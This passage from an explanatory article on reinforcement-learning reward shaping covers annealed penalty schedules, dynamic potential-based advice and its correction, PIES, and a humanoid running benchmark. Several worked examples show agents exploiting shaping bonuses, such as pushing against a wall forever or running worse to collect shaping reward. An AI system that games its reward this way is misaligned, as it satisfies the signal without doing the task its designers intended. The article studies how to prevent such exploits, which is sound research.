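| Four robot-arm tasks, target weight 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, average of three target weights | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Twelve control tasks, target weight 0.5 | Average task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |

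These gains are large, but each result comes from only three random seeds per setting. With a target weight of 0.75, both kinds of agent had a success rate near zero on the robot-arm tasks. At that weight, the penalties may have outweighed the reward for doing the task, in which case no schedule could have kept the agents doing it.

In some environments, the agents trained with the schedule did better at the task than the comparison agents but earned less of the full reward. Freitag and colleagues explain that the comparison agents had mostly exploited the behaviour terms without learning the task. This suggests that behaviour that lags behind changes in the reward can sometimes help the designer, because an agent that learns the task first may keep doing it even when the final reward favours something else. But a final reward that favours something else is wrong, and longer training on it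 could still destroy the good behaviour.

Freitag and colleagues found that the exact timing of the switch to the full reward made little difference. They compared fixed switching times with three automatic rules, which triggered the switch on a good fit to the estimated values, a task reward of 0.5, or a plateau in the task reward. Only switching after 250,000 steps did worse, because it was too early, but it was still better than using the full reward from the start. On a simulated swimming fish, the first two rules never triggered the switch. Phasing in the penalties over 200,000 steps was only slightly better than adding them at once.

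Freitag and colleagues' method also avoids a practical problem with changing weights. Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the buffer contains only the total reward, the agent keeps learning from rewards computed with old weights. They store the two parts of the reward separately and recalculate the total with the current weight. A designer who fades a shaping reward can do the same with R and F.

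Schedules of this kind don't always work. Freitag and colleagues cite a 2025 study of automated trucks in which Pathare and colleagues added reward terms in three stages and found the approach largely ineffective.

### Turning any bonus into a potential

If a designer could convert an arbitrary bonus into potential-based shaping, there would be no need to fade it. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2015, called dynamic potential-based advice. The potential depends on the action as well as the state, and the agent learns it during training:

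1. The designer chooses a bonus A(s, a), such as 1 for every step to the right.
2. The agent reverses the sign of the bonus and learns a second set of estimates, Φ(s, a), for the discounted sum of −A that will follow each action. It learns them in the same way as it learns its ordinary value estimates.
3. At each step, the agent receives the shaping reward F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and Φ(s′, a′) is the newly updated estimate.
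4. The agent learns its ordinary value estimates from R + F.

Once Φ has converged, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) plus the average discounted Φ at the next step. Substituting this into the formula for F gives A on average, so the agent receives the original bonus on average, now as a potential difference.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this does not preserve the optimal policy even if Φ starts at zero, contrary to what Harutyunyan and colleagues had claimed.

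For example, suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each push against the corridor's left-hand wall, and γ is 0.9. If it keeps pushing, Φ for that action settles at −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −10, so the shaping reward becomes 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 per push. From then on, pushing forever is worth 10 and walking to the goal is worth 0.656, so the exploit remains.

The mistake was to count from the agent's first step of training, when the shaping rewards cancel because Φ was zero. At any later time t, the future shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at that time. If the potential depended only on the state, this sum would be the same for every action and would not affect the choice. Here the sum is 10 for pushing and 0 for walking to the goal.

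To correct this, the agent adds the current Φ back when choosing an action. Pushing is then worth 10 − 10 = 0, so the agent walks to the goal.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a limit of 100 steps per episode. The bad advice gave a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the corrected method settled on the best policy, but agents using the original method did not, even when they explored more.

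The corrected method is safe, but good advice can still slow learning. When the bonus rewarded moves towards the goal, agents using the method learned more slowly than agents without any advice. The potential, Φ, keeps changing during training, so the correction can be larger than the shaping reward the agent has received. For example, if shaping has added 1 to a recommended action's value estimate but the action's Φ has since fallen to −3, adding Φ makes the action look worse by 2 than it would without shaping.

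### Fading the advice and leaving the reward alone

Behboudian and colleagues proposed an alternative called policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its ordinary estimates Q from the base reward only, and learns Φ separately from the advice. When it isn't exploring, it chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches zero. With C = 50, the advice lasts about 50 episodes.

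In the wall example, the advice adds 10ξ to the value of pushing, so the agent may push until ξ is close to zero. But Q never includes the bonus, so the agent doesn't have to unlearn it as it would after ordinary annealing. The agent still has to explore enough to learn where the goal is.

Agents using PIES learned the best policy in the small grid even with bad advice. Behboudian and colleagues also tested PIES with good advice on two larger tasks. In a 20-by-20 grid, the advice favoured moving right or down towards the goal in the opposite corner. In the other task, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, and the advice favoured pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. PIES agents learned faster than agents without advice on both tasks, over 50 runs on the larger grid and 30 on the pole task. The speed-up in the small grid was slight because agents could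 learn that task in very few episodes anyway.

However, the researchers chose C to suit the advice. In the four-cell grid, the best value was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, while the larger tasks used 100 and 200. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way. The researchers tested bad advice only in the four-cell grid, where an agent can easily find the goal by chance after the advice has faded. The experiments therefore don't show how well PIES recovers from bad advice when the goal is hard to find.

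### A running robot with both kinds of shaping

A designer who has a suitable function of the state can use it as a potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared this with direct shaping on a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed and turn at a commanded rate.

Jeon and colleagues used three shaping terms, for keeping the body upright, holding it about 0.60 metres high, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical. The direct version rewarded these qualities at every step, while the potential version rewarded changes in them. A third group trained without these terms. They ran each version ten times and judged the agents only by the remaining rewards, such as those for following commands and moving smoothly.

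Robots trained with potential-based shaping, direct shaping and no shaping all reached similar performance within 1,000 training rounds. Those with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and performed slightly better by the end. Their results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping. Robots trained without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this.

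The larger difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied each shaping weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large weights, the directly shaped robots ran less well in order to earn more shaping reward. The effect was strongest for the reward for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential version was much less sensitive to the weights. Even at the normal weights, the directly shaped robots ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the specified height, while those trained with the potential version ran at 0.639 metres.

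Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping formula because training was unstable with it, so the potential version was not exact. The learning algorithm still used γ = 0.99, so the omission added a hidden direct reward of 1% of the potential at every step, as in the earlier calculation for the plain difference. The height term had a weight of 2 in the direct version and 1 in the potential version, so its hidden reward was 1/200 as large as the direct one. Even at ten times the normal weight, the hidden reward was only 1/20 as large as the direct reward at its normal weight. This helps explain why changing the weights affected the robots so little despite the missing factor.

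### What is guaranteed when shaping changes during training?

The original theorem by Ng and colleagues assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change during training. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the shaping reward has to be

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The potentials then still cancel along the path, provided that they stay within fixed bounds and are zero wherever an episode ends.

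Bahrpeyma's framework, from August 2026, applies this to annealing. Multiplying the whole shaping reward by a falling weight, as *PhysEDA* does, gives wₖ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]. The exact form is

γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

The simpler version leaves an extra reward of γ(wₖ − wₖ₊₁)Φ(s′) at each step. If w falls evenly over a million steps, the extra reward is at most a millionth of the potential, which is usually negligible. If w changes only between episodes, the extra reward disappears, because the potential stays fixed within each episode.

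Exact potential-based shaping already preserves the best policy, so the reason to fade it is to help learning. *PhysEDA* fades the shaping because strong shaping can dominate the base reward when training time is limited. But removing it too abruptly can disrupt a good policy.

In the first corridor example, γ = 0.9 and the potential is minus the number of steps left. After training, the agent in cell 0 estimates the value of going right at 5.66 and of pushing against the wall at 5.59. If the designer then removes the shaping, the next step to the right earns 0 instead of 1.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for going right falls to 5.52, so the agent now prefers the wall. Further learning corrects this error, but the designer can prevent it by adding (w − w′)Φ(s) to every estimate when the shaping weight changes from w to w′. Here the weight changes from 1 to 0 and Φ = −5 in cell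 0, so the adjustment subtracts 5 from both estimates there and restores their correct values for the base reward.

Replay buffers create another difficulty. Suppose the agent stored a step between states with potentials of −5 and −4, and the potentials have since doubled. With γ = 0.9, the reward for that step depends on which values the program uses:

| Potentials used | Shaping reward |
| --- | --- |
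| Both old | 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4 |
| Both new | 0.9 × (−8) + 10 = 2.8 |
| Old for departure, new for arrival | 0.9 × (−8) + 5 = −2.2 |

The last option penalizes a step in the right direction and breaks the guarantee. Using both old values keeps the original rewards, but the buffer then mixes steps from many potentials. Using both new values gives valid shaping for the current potential, but the agent has to adapt every time the potential changes. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem doesn't show whether a neural network will learn reliably in either case.

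The framework sorts methods into four groups: those that preserve the best policy exactly, those that recover it only in the limit, those with some other formal result, and those with no formal result. PIES belongs to the second group because its advice fades to zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues originally claimed an exact guarantee for their method, but Bahrpeyma now lists it as having none.

Of the 21 methods Bahrpeyma counted, none both adjusted its shaping to measured task performance and preserved the best policy exactly. The selection was not systematic, and nothing in the theory rules out such a method. One promising approach is to learn the potential and always calculate the shaping reward from the difference in potential. A 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko does this with judgements from a vision-language model and recalculates stored rewards whenever the potential changes. Bahrpeyma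 has not confirmed the method's claimed guarantee, because the published description does not specify whether it updates the potentials of both states or only that of the state the agent arrives in.
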